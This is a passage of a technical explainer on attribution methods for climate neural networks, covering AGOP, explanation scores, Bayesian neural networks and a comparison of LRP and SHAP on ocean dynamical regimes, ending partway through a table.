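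For f = x₁ − x₂ at (1, 0), the AGOP pattern is (0.71, −0.71), while the attributions are (1, 0). The input's projection onto the AGOP pattern is (0.5, −0.5), which gives the correct output of 1 but includes cooling in the second region, where the year was average. An AGOP map shows a pattern that would produce the forecast, and some of its coloured regions may not correspond to anything present in the input.

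Attribution and AGOP can also differ in sign. For f = −x at x = 1, the attribution is −1 because the input lowers the output, while AGOP gives +1 because it follows the sign of the anomaly.

Building the matrix took 188 seconds, after which each explanation took 0.005 seconds. For a map with 13,680 grid points, the full matrix would have 187 million entries, so Hui and colleagues suggest approximations for larger inputs.

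AGOP's high robustness follows largely from its formula, which uses the same matrix M for every input. Similar states must therefore get similar explanations, even where the network's response changes abruptly. AGOP's attribution scores of 0.83 to 0.95 are better evidence for the method, because the formula does not guarantee them for a nonlinear network, but they come from one extreme event. Hui and colleagues also steered the Zebiak–Cane model itself along the patterns, which tests the patterns' physical relevance more directly than any of the four scores.

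### Objections to the scores

Bommer and colleagues measure robustness by adding independent noise to every grid point. This creates unrealistic inputs in which neighbouring temperatures no longer vary together, so a method can score worse because of how it behaves on maps that never occur. Hui and colleagues avoid this by comparing an explanation with those of similar states from the simulation. However, they use the closest 1% of the training data, which is 3,600 states, and for a record El Niño most of these are probably much milder events, for which a different explanation may be correct.

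Higgs and colleagues object to robustness as a goal. Near a tipping point, or near the centre of the Lorenz system, a small change can have a large effect, and a good explanation should then change sharply too. An analyst who picks the most robust method may therefore miss this sensitivity.

They also object to the usual tests of faithfulness, because replacing the most important grid points breaks the physical balance between variables. A network's prediction may then change because the altered map is strange rather than because the replaced points were important. They again recommend altering physically coherent groups together.

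Localisation measures how well an explanation highlights a region chosen in advance, so it assumes that the network uses that region. If a network dates maps without using the North Atlantic, a correct explanation scores lower than one that wrongly highlights it. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that their low scores may result from choosing the wrong region or the wrong size.

Some scores conflict, so a map that does well on one can do badly on another. On a row of three grid points, the map (1, 1, 1) has a coherence of 1, the maximum, and a sparseness of 0. The map (0, 0, 1) has a coherence of 0 and a sparseness of 0.67, the highest possible for three points. Hui and colleagues prefer coherence because most physical fields are smooth. This preference suits the broad temperature patterns of El Niño, but a sparse map could be closer to the truth for a narrow weather front or a band of water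 vapour.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between attribution methods part of the training objective, so that the developer can control how much the methods disagree. This may help a company that has to give its customers one consistent explanation. It is a drawback for a climate scientist, because agreement that comes partly from the training is no longer independent evidence about what the network learned.

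## Explaining a Bayesian neural network

Retraining a network many times shows how much its explanations vary, but each additional network requires a full training run. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is trained only once, and an analyst can then sample many networks from it, explain each one, and see where the explanation maps agree.

### Training a distribution of weights

Training starts from a prior p(W), a distribution that describes the weights W before the network has seen any data. Clare and colleagues used a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every weight. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood p(D | W), the probability that a network with weights W gives to the correct answers in the training data D:

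p(W | D) = p(D | W) · p(W) / p(D)

The result, p(W | D), is the posterior. It gives the most probability to weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is the average likelihood over all possible weights, and nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network.

Variational inference avoids this calculation by adjusting a simpler distribution q(W) until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual choice is an independent normal distribution for each weight, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2026) writes as

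ELBO = average of log p(D | W) over q − KL(q ‖ prior)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term of the ELBO is higher when the fit is good, and the second lowers the ELBO as q moves away from the prior. The ELBO also equals log p(D) minus the KL divergence of q from the posterior. Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, a higher ELBO means that q approximates the posterior better.

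For one weight with the standard prior, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), where μ and σ are the weight's mean and standard deviation. The penalty is zero if the weight keeps its prior and 2.3 if μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Training makes this change only if the change improves the fit by more than the penalty.

This balance is delicate in practice. Arens (2022), in *Detecting Climate Patterns*, trained a BNN with two hidden layers of ten units to date temperature maps, following Barnes and colleagues. Changing the weight of the KL term by a factor of ten could make the BNN fail partly or completely. With good settings, it overfitted less than an ordinary network. Its test error was 1.25 times its training error, compared with 2.18 times for the ordinary network. But on average it recognised climate change in the maps only from 1994, 14 years later than the ordinary network.

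Assuming that the weights are independent can make explanations look too certain. Suppose two neighbouring grid points always have the same anomaly, and the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The data then determine only the sum of the weights, say 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the exact posterior, each weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, because a low w₂ can offset a high w₁. Independent distributions can't represent this trade-off, so the best such approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.1. The standard deviation of each point's attribution is then also seven times too small.

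### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

To predict the class y of a new map x, the BNN averages the predictions of S sampled networks:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, Wₛ)

Two kinds of uncertainty affect this average. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the weights, which more training data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. In the dating task, for example, a warm year in the 1990s can look just like a cool year in the 2000s, so even a perfect network could not tell them apart.

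The entropy of a prediction measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

H = −Σ p · ln p

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. Its maximum, when all classes are equally likely, is the logarithm of the number of classes. The following examples use four sampled networks that classify inputs as either the 1990s or the 2000s.

| Map | Probability of the 2000s in the four networks | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the single predictions | Difference |
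|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The ambiguous map and the unfamiliar map have the same entropy for different reasons. The difference in the last column, called mutual information, isolates the epistemic part, as *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) uses mutual information in the same way but labels the entropy of the prediction aleatoric. This label is misleading because almost all the entropy in the last row comes from disagreement between the networks.

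In the talk *Computer, how likely is it that I need my coat tomorrow?*, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2023) expect a BNN to spread its probability evenly over the classes if the input truly differs from the training data. This would be useful in a changing climate, but training with the ELBO doesn't guarantee it. The sampled networks may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and then the entropy stays low.

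AI weather models mostly produce a range of forecasts by varying the initial state of the atmosphere. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* classifies the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric and notes that epistemic uncertainty has received little attention in AI weather modeling.

### Why LRP needs sampled networks

LRP divides each contribution zⱼₖ by the sum zₖ. If the weights are distributions, the contribution and the sum are both random, and the ratio becomes very large when the sum is close to zero. The average of the ratio therefore differs from the ratio of the averages. The relevance arriving from the layer above also depends on random weights, so no simple formula gives the distribution of relevance at the inputs.

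Replacing each weight with its mean makes LRP easy to apply, but LRP then explains a network that may behave differently from the BNN. For example, f = v · ReLU(u · x) could have two equally likely pairs of weights, (u, v) = (1, 2) and (−1, −2). At x = 1, the outputs are 2 and 0, so the average prediction is 1. Both mean weights are zero, so the network with mean weights predicts 0 and LRP gives x no relevance.

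*How Much Can I Trust You?* proposes explaining the sampled networks instead. The procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Fix the input map, the output target and, if the method uses one, the baseline.
2. Draw one value for every weight to obtain a sampled network.
3. Explain the sampled network as if it were an ordinary one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times, and study the distribution of attributions at each grid point.

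Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the mean of these maps equals the explanation of the average output for the gradient, integrated gradients, and the z rule in ReLU networks. The analyst can therefore explain the average output without holding all the sampled networks in memory at once. The equality also holds for exact SHAP values with a fixed baseline set, because the SHAP values of a sum of functions are the sums of their SHAP values. Bykov and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the LRP maps of Clare and colleagues, who used the epsilon rule and tanh units. A mean of such maps summarises many explanations but doesn't exactly explain the average prediction.

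### Eight networks and two grid points

Suppose eight sampled networks give the following attributions for the score of the 2000s. Point A lies in the Indian Ocean and point B in the North Atlantic. To keep the example small, all other attributions are zero.

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Point B | −4 | 5 | −2 | 3 | −5 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
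| Score | 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

A quantile map shows one chosen percentile of the attributions at every grid point. The summaries in the example use linear interpolation between the sorted values.

| Point | Mean | 5th percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| B | 0 | −4.65 | −3.25 | 3.25 | 4.65 |

Bykov and colleagues call the 5th-percentile map the intersection and the 95th-percentile map the union. A point is positive in the intersection if at least about 95% of the sampled networks give it positive relevance, and in the union if at least about 5% do. Point A is positive in both, while point B is strongly positive in the union and strongly negative in the intersection.

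The names "intersection" and "union" fit only evidence in favour of a class. If every network gave a point a relevance between −3 and −1, the intersection would show about −3 and the union about −1. Reliable evidence against a class therefore comes from points that are negative even in the union.

Clare and colleagues used a sign-consistency map. It colours a point only if its 25th and 75th percentiles have the same sign, so at least about three quarters of the networks agree on the sign. Point A would be red and point B white.

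A quantile map combines values from different networks, so it is not the explanation of any single one. In the example, the 5th percentiles add up to −2.65, although no network has a score below −1.

The published tests of these summaries use images. *How Much Can I Trust You?* replaced the most relevant pixels with random values and measured how fast the score of the correct class fell. For 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs, the 5th-percentile map identified the most relevant pixels better than ordinary LRP but was worse at identifying moderately relevant ones. The median map was almost the same as ordinary LRP.

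Bykov and colleagues placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, so the network should rely only on the digit. With 100 independently trained networks, almost all the positive relevance in the intersection fell on the digit, compared with 94% for the mean map and 77% for the union. However, the intersection covered so little of the digit that it ranked digit pixels below the background on average. Digit pixels probably receive strong attributions of both signs, which makes their 5th percentile very negative. The intersection is therefore useful for finding reliable positive points, but its other values should not be read as a ranking.

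A stable sign shows that the networks agree, but they may all rely on an irrelevant feature. Bykov and colleagues trained an image classifier that learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark, which remained relevant even in the intersection. A BNN trained on climate simulations could likewise rely consistently on an error that all the simulations share.

### Choices and their traps

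Bykov and colleagues found 100 samples enough for a stable, coarse picture of the uncertainty. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a more general guide. Their bound on the error of the mean map has one term for the approximate posterior and one for the limited number of samples. For attributions between 0 and 1, N grid points and S samples, the second term is

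√(ln(2N/δ) / 2S)

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 13,680 grid points, 100 samples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.26 for all points at once. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,600 samples. This is a worst case, and the typical error is much smaller. If the attributions at a point have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 samples is usually off by about 0.02.

The bound doesn't cover percentiles, and the 5th percentile of 100 values depends on only the few lowest ones. Sign-consistency maps are also unreliable with few samples. If a point's sign is random, the chance that at least six of eight networks agree is 29%, so an eight-sample map could colour more than a quarter of such points. With 100 networks, the chance that at least 75 agree is less than one in a million. Drawing more samples doesn't correct the posterior approximation. In the example with two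 interchangeable weights, a million draws would still have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.7.

Scaling each map separately exaggerates weak explanations. Attributions of 0.02 and −0.01 become 1 and −0.5, the same as attributions of 4 and −2. Clare and colleagues divided all LRP values by the largest absolute value in any sampled network. Bykov and colleagues divided all positive values by the single largest one, and then counted how often each point exceeded a threshold of 0.05. One extreme map can distort this common scale. In the example, the largest positive value is 5, so point A always exceeds the threshold. If one network had a value of 100 somewhere, point A would fall to between 0.02 and 0.04, below the threshold in all eight networks. The z rule can produce such extreme values when contributions nearly cancel.

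The explained output must be the same for every sampled network. Software often explains the class with the highest score, which can differ between samples. In the earlier example, the scores were 3x₁ + x₂ for the 2000s and 3x₁ − x₂ for the 1990s, so a warm anomaly in region 2 had a positive attribution for one decade and a negative one for the other. Two nearly identical networks that predict different decades could therefore give region 2 attributions of opposite sign. Explaining the difference between two fixed scores is safer than explaining one fixed score, because a term shared by all the scores can vary freely between samples and add spread to the maps of raw scores.

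Averaging can cancel opposite strategies. Point B has a mean attribution of 0, although the average size of its attributions, 3.5, is larger than at point A. It counts against the 2000s in networks 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have an average score of 0, and in favour in the other four, which average 6. Bykov and colleagues cluster the maps to reveal such groups. They sorted the explanations of one image of trousers into seven clusters. In an earlier version of the paper, Bykov and colleagues (2021) described the clusters as the main prediction strategies of the BNN, but in the published version they call them an exploratory view and don't assume that the clusters match separate peaks of the posterior.

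A white area in a sign-consistency map can mean that the networks disagree strongly, as at point B, or that the point has little effect on any network's prediction, as when its attributions lie between −0.1 and 0.1 in every network. Clare and colleagues mention this ambiguity and also show the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A map of the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles separates the two cases, because the range is 6.5 at point B and at most 0.2 at the irrelevant point.

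The attribution method can add to the spread of explanations across sampled networks or hide it. KernelSHAP gives different results in each run, so the spread includes variation between runs as well as between networks. Chen and colleagues show that the total variance at a point is the variance between networks plus the average variance between runs on the same network. Explaining each network at least twice lets the analyst separate the two. LRP has no random step, but its alpha-1-beta-0 rule can give almost the same pattern whatever the upper layers do. Maps of sampled networks that differ mainly in those layers would then agree because of the rule.

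### Cheaper routes to many networks

Many networks that scientists already use are not Bayesian. If a network was trained with dropout, an analyst can leave dropout on afterwards, so that each random choice of units acts as a sampled network. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this amounts to a form of variational inference, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The Laplace approximation instead places a normal distribution around the trained weights. This distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely worsens the fit and narrow where the fit worsens quickly.

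Both methods work with an existing network and explore variations of one solution. Independently trained networks can reach quite different solutions, but each one needs a full training run. Bykov and colleagues compared all three approaches on the digits, using 100 maps per image and the epsilon rule. The table shows the share of positive relevance that fell on the digit. A random map scores 0.25.

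| Source of the networks | Single network with mean weights | Mean map | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | – | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Dropout | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

For the two methods that take little compute, the mean map was no better than the map of a single network, so their benefit comes from the spread. The intersection from the Laplace approximation was also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.41 across images. Chen and colleagues found that the mean map of independently trained networks matched known disturbances in electrical signals better than the map of one network, though not equally for every type of disturbance.

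*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) presents three networks sampled from one Laplace-approximated posterior. All three classify a signal correctly and with similar entropy, but their explanations differ, so low entropy does not guarantee a stable explanation.

Another way to save effort is to make only part of the network Bayesian. *B-ExposNet* (2026), a CNN that maps electromagnetic fields, has fixed filters and puts distributions only on the weights of its final dense layers, because variational inference on the filters would take a lot of computation and make training unstable. The sampled networks all detect the same features and differ only in how they combine them, so the spread of their maps leaves out uncertainty about the features. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting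 Uncertainty Estimation* keeps the whole network Bayesian but includes a variant that centres the prior on the weights of an ordinary trained network, which gives training a better starting point.

### Attributing the uncertainty itself

The spread of explanations shows where the networks use an input differently. To find which inputs make the prediction uncertain, *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) uses gradients of the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which show how a small change in an input would change each type of uncertainty.

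Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, attribute the variance of the networks' outputs instead. Input times gradient is unsuitable for this purpose because variance grows with the square of the inputs. In networks that are linear without a constant, the attributions would add up to twice the variance. Bley and colleagues explain each network separately and then compute the covariance of the attributions:

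Cᵢⱼ = covariance of Rᵢ and Rⱼ over the networks

If the attributions in each network add up to its output, the entries of this matrix add up to the variance of the output. To reduce the matrix to a map, the analyst can keep only the diagonal, which is the variance at each point, or sum each row, which also includes interactions with other points.

In the example with eight networks, the scores have a variance of 9.5.

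| Point | Variance | Covariance with the other point | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2.25 | −1.75 |
| B | 13.5 | −2.25 | 11.25 |

The row sums add up to 9.5. Point A has a negative value because its attribution tends to be high when point B's is low, which keeps the scores closer together.

The two summaries differ most for neighbouring grid points. Suppose half the networks give two identical points the attributions (2, 0) and the other half give them (0, 2). Every network predicts 2, but each point's attribution has a variance of 1. The covariance is −1, so both row sums are zero. The networks differ in which point they use, but this causes no uncertainty in the prediction, although a map of the variances alone would suggest that it does.

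In tests on regression datasets, Bley and colleagues found the covariance method substantially more faithful than applying ordinary attribution methods directly to the variance. The covariance method explains only disagreement between networks. If all the networks give the same output for an ambiguous map, the variance is zero and the method has nothing to attribute.

### Later uses in climate and weather research

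Bayesian neural networks remain rare in climate research, and few of the studies that use them examine the spread of the explanations. Arens mapped the weights of a network with a single hidden unit instead of using LRP. For temperature, the average variance of the weights was 3.54 times their average absolute mean, and Arens concluded that the uncertainty limits the value of the patterns. This ratio depends on the scale of the weights, because a variance has squared units. Arens also treated each grid point separately. If 50 neighbouring weights have the same mean and independent errors, the relative uncertainty of their sum is about one seventh that of each weight, so the regional patterns could be more reliable than the individual weights.

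In the conference abstract *Combining Bayesian Neural Networks with explainable AI techniques for trustworthy probabilistic post-processing*, Clare, Ben Bouallegue and colleagues (2023) describe a network that corrects temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It predicts the distribution of the forecast error from inputs such as the forecast, snow depth and sea ice. They trained it on data from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 2013. One version has distributions over its weights. The other has fixed weights, so its predicted distribution captures only data uncertainty and each input has only one explanation. They used LRP to check whether the network relies on physically reasonable variables, but the abstract gives no relevance values.

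*Predictability of Southern Ocean dissolved oxygen* (Navarra, 2025), also a conference abstract, reports a BNN that forecasts oxygen better than linear regression or the assumption that nothing changes. The BNN's entropy rises under a changing climate. According to integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, buoyancy frequency, a measure of how stably the water is layered, is critical for two-year forecasts, while mixing and salinity matter more at eight years. The abstract doesn't report how far the sampled networks agree on which inputs matter. A related journal article, *Long term predictability of Southern Ocean surface nutrients using explainable neural networks* (Navarra, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), covers surface nutrients instead of oxygen.

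## A worked case: ocean regimes explained with both LRP and SHAP

Clare and colleagues applied LRP and SHAP values to the same Bayesian neural network, which assigns points of the ocean to six dynamical regimes. These regimes are areas where the same few forces dominate the circulation. The labels come from the equations of ocean physics, so readers can compare the two methods with each other and with a theory that predates the network.

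### Six regimes from one equation

Sonnewald, Wunsch and Heimbach identified the regimes in 2019. They used ECCO, a reconstruction of the ocean from 1992 to 2013 that fits a numerical model to observations. Their starting point was the budget of vorticity, the local spin of the water, summed from the surface to the sea floor:

βV = (∇p_b × ∇H)/ρ₀ + (∇ × τ)/ρ₀ + ∇ × A + ∇ × B

The Coriolis parameter measures the deflection that the Earth's rotation causes, and β is its rate of change with latitude. V is the northward flow through the whole water column, so the left side is the vorticity change from moving north or south. The first term on the right is the effect of the bottom pressure p_b on a sea floor whose depth H varies. The second is the curl, or twisting effect, of the stress τ from the wind and the sea floor. A stands for nonlinear interactions, B for friction within the water and ρ₀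 for a reference density.

The five terms give five numbers at every grid point. Sonnewald, Wunsch and Heimbach sorted the points into six groups with k-means clustering. This method assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Clare and colleagues label the groups A to F. They also graded how important each input should be in each regime, based on the sizes of the terms.

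| Regime | Character | Expected importance of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A, nonlinear | Strong nonlinear term; western edges of the oceans and rough sea floor | High for all |
| B, Southern Ocean | Almost absent from the North Atlantic | High for all |
| C, transitional | Positive vorticity from the wind, negative from the flow and the sea floor; areas where deep water forms | High for wind and Coriolis, medium for the rest |
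| D, northern Sverdrup | Negative vorticity from the wind, positive from the flow; includes the North Atlantic subtropical gyre | Medium for Coriolis, low for the rest |
| E, southern Sverdrup | Positive vorticity from the wind, negative from the flow; includes much of the subpolar gyre | High for Coriolis, medium for the rest |
| F, momentum-driven | All terms small; includes the North Atlantic Drift | Medium for all |

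A gyre is a basin-wide circular current. In a Sverdrup balance, the wind balances the northward or southward flow. The grades are independent of LRP and SHAP values, but they are a rough guide because they measure how large a term is, while a classifier needs inputs that differ between regimes. If the wind term were equally strong in regimes A and B, it would get a high grade in both but would not separate them.

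The grade for regime D shows the problem. Clare and colleagues expect the wind to have low importance there, although it is one of the two forces that define the regime. Sonnewald and Lguensat, who built the earlier network in *Revealing the impact of global heating on North Atlantic circulation using transparent machine learning* (2021), expected the wind to dominate in regime D.

### The network and its errors

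Climate model archives rarely contain all five terms of the equation, so Sonnewald and Lguensat trained their network on eight inputs that are easier to obtain. These are the curl of the wind stress, the depth of the sea floor, the sea level, the Coriolis parameter, and the north-south and east-west gradients of depth and sea level. Depth and sea level are proxies for the pressure on the sloping sea floor. The Coriolis parameter and the sea level gradients determine the surface current in geostrophic balance, where the deflection by the Earth's rotation offsets the pressure differences.

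An automatic search over networks with two to five layers led them to a dense network with hidden layers of 24, 24, 16 and 16 tanh units. They trained 50 copies and averaged the predicted probabilities. Clare and colleagues kept the layers but replaced the fixed weights with distributions. Their network classifies each grid point on its own, from its eight input values, but they plot the attributions as maps. Most of the inputs vary smoothly from point to point, so one would expect the LRP maps to be spatially coherent, though Clare and colleagues call this coherence striking.

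Clare and colleagues held out the whole Atlantic, between 80°W and 20°E, which has about 40,000 points. They trained on about 85,000 points from the other oceans and used another 20,000 to monitor training. Holding out a basin is a much stricter test than holding out random points, whose neighbours would be in the training data.

The test might not detect a network's reliance on latitude. The Coriolis parameter depends only on latitude, so a network could use it to learn that points near 55°S usually belong to regime B. This rule would also work in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean, but it would be of little use if the regimes moved in a warmer climate, because the Coriolis parameter would stay the same.

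The Bayesian network classified 80% of the Atlantic points correctly in the preprint and 74% in the published article. Clare and colleagues describe both figures as approximately the accuracy of the deterministic network, but the difference may be larger than this suggests. The shares of correct classifications that Sonnewald and Lguensat report for each regime imply that the deterministic network was 84% accurate on 40,328 points, about the size of the Atlantic test set. Averaging 50 networks may explain part of its advantage.

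Most of the Bayesian network's errors involve regime A, a mixture of several smaller regimes that was also the hardest class for the earlier network. The Bayesian network also confuses regimes C and E near 30°S, where the two meet. Its predictions have high entropy there, and its wrong predictions generally have higher entropy than its correct ones. Clare, in *Should I trust my neural network?*, describes the network as usually very certain when it is right and unsure when it is wrong.

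Around Greenland, the network often picks the wrong regime but gives the correct one almost as much probability. Off the north coast of South America, the probability of the wrong regime exceeds that of the correct one by almost 1, so even confident predictions there can be wrong.

### How they computed the two explanations

Clare and colleagues sampled networks from the Bayesian network and explained each one with both methods. For LRP they chose the epsilon rule because it handles noise well. However, the published article gives ε as 10⁻⁷, which is so small that it has almost no effect on noise, so in practice they used the z rule. For example, a unit whose contributions nearly cancel, summing to 0.01, still passes on 99.999% of its relevance.

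Clare and colleagues computed exact SHAP values, which for the whole Atlantic requires about 10 million subset evaluations per sampled network. They avoided KernelSHAP because their inputs are dependent. Exact values have no sampling error, but they still depend on how the calculation fills in the missing inputs, which Clare and colleagues don't specify. If they drew the missing values from the whole dataset, some combinations would pair a tropical Coriolis parameter with a Southern Ocean sea level.

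They drew sign-consistency maps for both methods. They then graded each input's typical attribution as high, medium or low, with a plus sign if the input supports the prediction and a minus sign if it counts against it.

### Four places in the Atlantic

The next table gives the grades for four places where the physics is well known. The LRP grade comes before the slash and the SHAP grade after it. H, M and L stand for high, medium and low, and ± means the 25th percentile is negative and the 75th is positive. The two depth gradients share a column.

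| Place | Wind | Depth | Sea level | Coriolis | Depth gradients | Sea level gradient, east-west | Sea level gradient, north-south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Stream, after it leaves the continental shelf | H+ / H+ | M− / M− | L / M− | H+ / M+ | M− / L | H± / H− | M+ / M+ |
| North Atlantic Drift | M+ / H+ | L / L | M+ / M+ | H− / M+ | L / L | M− / M+ | H− / L |
| Wind gyre | H+ / H+ | M− / L | L / L | H− / L | L / L | M+ / M+ | L / L |
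| Mid-Atlantic Ridge within the gyre | M± / H+ | H− / M− | M− / L | H− / L | M− / M− | H+ / M+ | M+ / M+ |

The explanations fit the theory best for the Gulf Stream. Before the current leaves the coast, the slope of the sea floor guides it, and the LRP maps show the depth gradients as relevant there. After it leaves the coast, the wind and the Earth's rotation drive it across the Atlantic, and both methods give these two inputs positive attributions. The depth gradients count against the prediction further out, and Clare and colleagues suggest that the network keeps using them in the same way after the physics has changed.

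The two methods disagree most clearly about the North Atlantic Drift. With SHAP values, the wind, the Coriolis parameter, the sea level and its east-west gradient all support the prediction. Clare and colleagues see this as strong agreement with theory, because the current is geostrophic. With LRP, the Coriolis parameter counts strongly against the prediction, which contradicts the theory. But the SHAP result fits the theory less well than they suggest. A geostrophic current flows along lines of equal sea level, so a current that runs mainly eastward needs a north-south slope. The importance of the north-south gradient is low with SHAP values and strongly negative with LRP.

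**Wind gyre.** Theory attributes gyres largely to the curl of the wind stress, and both methods give the curl a high positive attribution. Theory also gives the Earth's rotation a role, which neither method reproduces. Clare and colleagues suspect that the network handles the small values of the Coriolis parameter near the equator badly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the caption of their map places the gyre near 30°S, where the Coriolis parameter is already half its value at the pole. Their text, however, calls the gyre North Atlantic.

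The network predicts the right regime at the Mid-Atlantic Ridge with high certainty, but LRP and SHAP both show the depth counting against that prediction. Clare and colleagues conclude that the network identifies the ridge but can't weight it properly, and that reliable predictions there should depend more on the sea level gradients.

Sonnewald and Lguensat had found a similar pattern with LRP in regime D and took it as confirmation of the physics, because the sea floor is not a main force in that regime. Their interpretation is at least as plausible. Regime A is typical of rough sea floor, so a ridge is reasonable evidence for regime A and against the gyre's regime, even where other inputs outweigh it. A negative attribution shows that an input pointed towards another answer, which can also happen in a well-trained network.

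### Forty-two comparisons

Clare and colleagues also compared the grades over the whole area of each regime. The table gives their results for LRP before the slash and for SHAP values after it. A ± means that the sign differs between the hemispheres or, for the north-south gradient in regime F, between the two percentiles.

| Regime | Wind | Depth | Sea level | Coriolis | Depth gradients | Sea level gradient, east-west | Sea level gradient, north-south |
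|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M− / M+ | M+ / H+ | H+ / H+ | M+ / M+ | L / L | H− / H+ | M− / L |
| B | H+ / H+ | M− / M+ | H+ / H+ | L / H+ | L / L | L / L | L / L |
| C | H+ / H+ | M± / M± | L / H+ | L / M+ | L / L | L / H+ | L / L |
| D | H+ / H+ | M− / L | M± / M± | M− / M+ | L / L | M+ / M+ | L / L |
| E | H+ / H+ | L / L | H+ / H+ | H− / M− | L / L | H+ / H+ | M+ / L |
| F | M− / H+ | M− / L | M− / M− | M− / M+ | L / L | M+ / M+ | M± / L |

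The two methods have the same grade in 25 of the 42 cells. Shuffling each method's grades at random among the cells would produce about 10 matches, so the agreement is not due to chance alone. But in 11 of the 25 matches, both methods rate the input as unimportant. Among the other 31 cells, the methods have the same grade in 14 and opposite signs in 6. In most of the remaining 11, one method gives the input some importance and the other gives it a low grade.

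Clare and colleagues conclude that LRP and SHAP values generally agree and that their study has no disagreement problem. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed would probably see one, since most of them count opposite signs and different top features as disagreement. In regime F, the wind has the only high SHAP grade but a negative LRP grade, so a scientist with only the SHAP map would name it as the main evidence for the regime, while one with only the LRP map would name it as evidence against.

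Clare and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the two methods' different approaches or to high entropy. The second explanation has some support in their tables. The methods' grades differ in 11 of the 19 cells where the LRP values vary moderately or strongly between sampled networks, but only 6 of the 23 cells where they vary little. Five of the six opposite signs also occur in the cells with more variation.

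High entropy can't explain the disagreement between LRP and SHAP in regime C, however, because the network is quite certain there. Three inputs have low LRP values in that regime but are important according to their SHAP values. Clare and colleagues suggest that the wind has such a large weight in the network that the LRP values of all other inputs look small by comparison. Because they allow for either explanation, almost any difference between the two methods would be compatible with their conclusion.

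The grades match the theoretical expectations less well than Clare and colleagues' discussion suggests. Ignoring signs, the importance matches the expected level in 17 of the 42 cells for LRP and in 15 for SHAP values, while random shuffling would produce about 14 and 13 matches. The general agreement with physical intuition that they report therefore comes mainly from the wind and from selected places such as the Gulf Stream. The theoretical grades are probably too coarse to test the explanations, since they are based on the sizes of the terms in the equation.

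Sonnewald and Lguensat warned against interpreting relevance directly in terms of the theory that guided the choice of inputs, partly because the absence of a term can also be evidence for a regime.

### Which output LRP explained

In all six cases where the methods give opposite signs, the LRP value is negative and the SHAP value is positive. Random differences between the methods would probably go in both directions, so the cause is likely systematic, and the output target is a good candidate.

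Clare and colleagues say that LRP considers all regimes simultaneously, while SHAP values treat each regime separately. In the training course *Explainable AI*, Prieto Nemesio and Clare (2024) likewise list calculating relevance for all outputs jointly as an advantage of LRP. Clare and colleagues do not say which output the backward pass started from, but the archived code, *maikejulie/DNN4Cli* (2022), is public, so other researchers can rerun the analysis with a known target.

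If LRP did start from all six class scores at once, it explained a quantity that has no influence on the predicted regime. In the last layer, the z rule gives a hidden unit with the value aⱼ the following relevance, apart from the biases:

Rⱼ = Σ_c aⱼ wⱼ_c

Here wⱼ_c is the weight from the unit to the score of regime c, and the whole expression is the unit's contribution to the sum of the six scores. Adding 10 to every score raises the sum by 60 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

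In the earlier example with two decades, the scores were 3x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂, and the input was (1, 1). The next table gives the explanations for three possible targets, with a baseline of zero for the SHAP values.

| Calculation | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP from both scores jointly | 6 | 0 |
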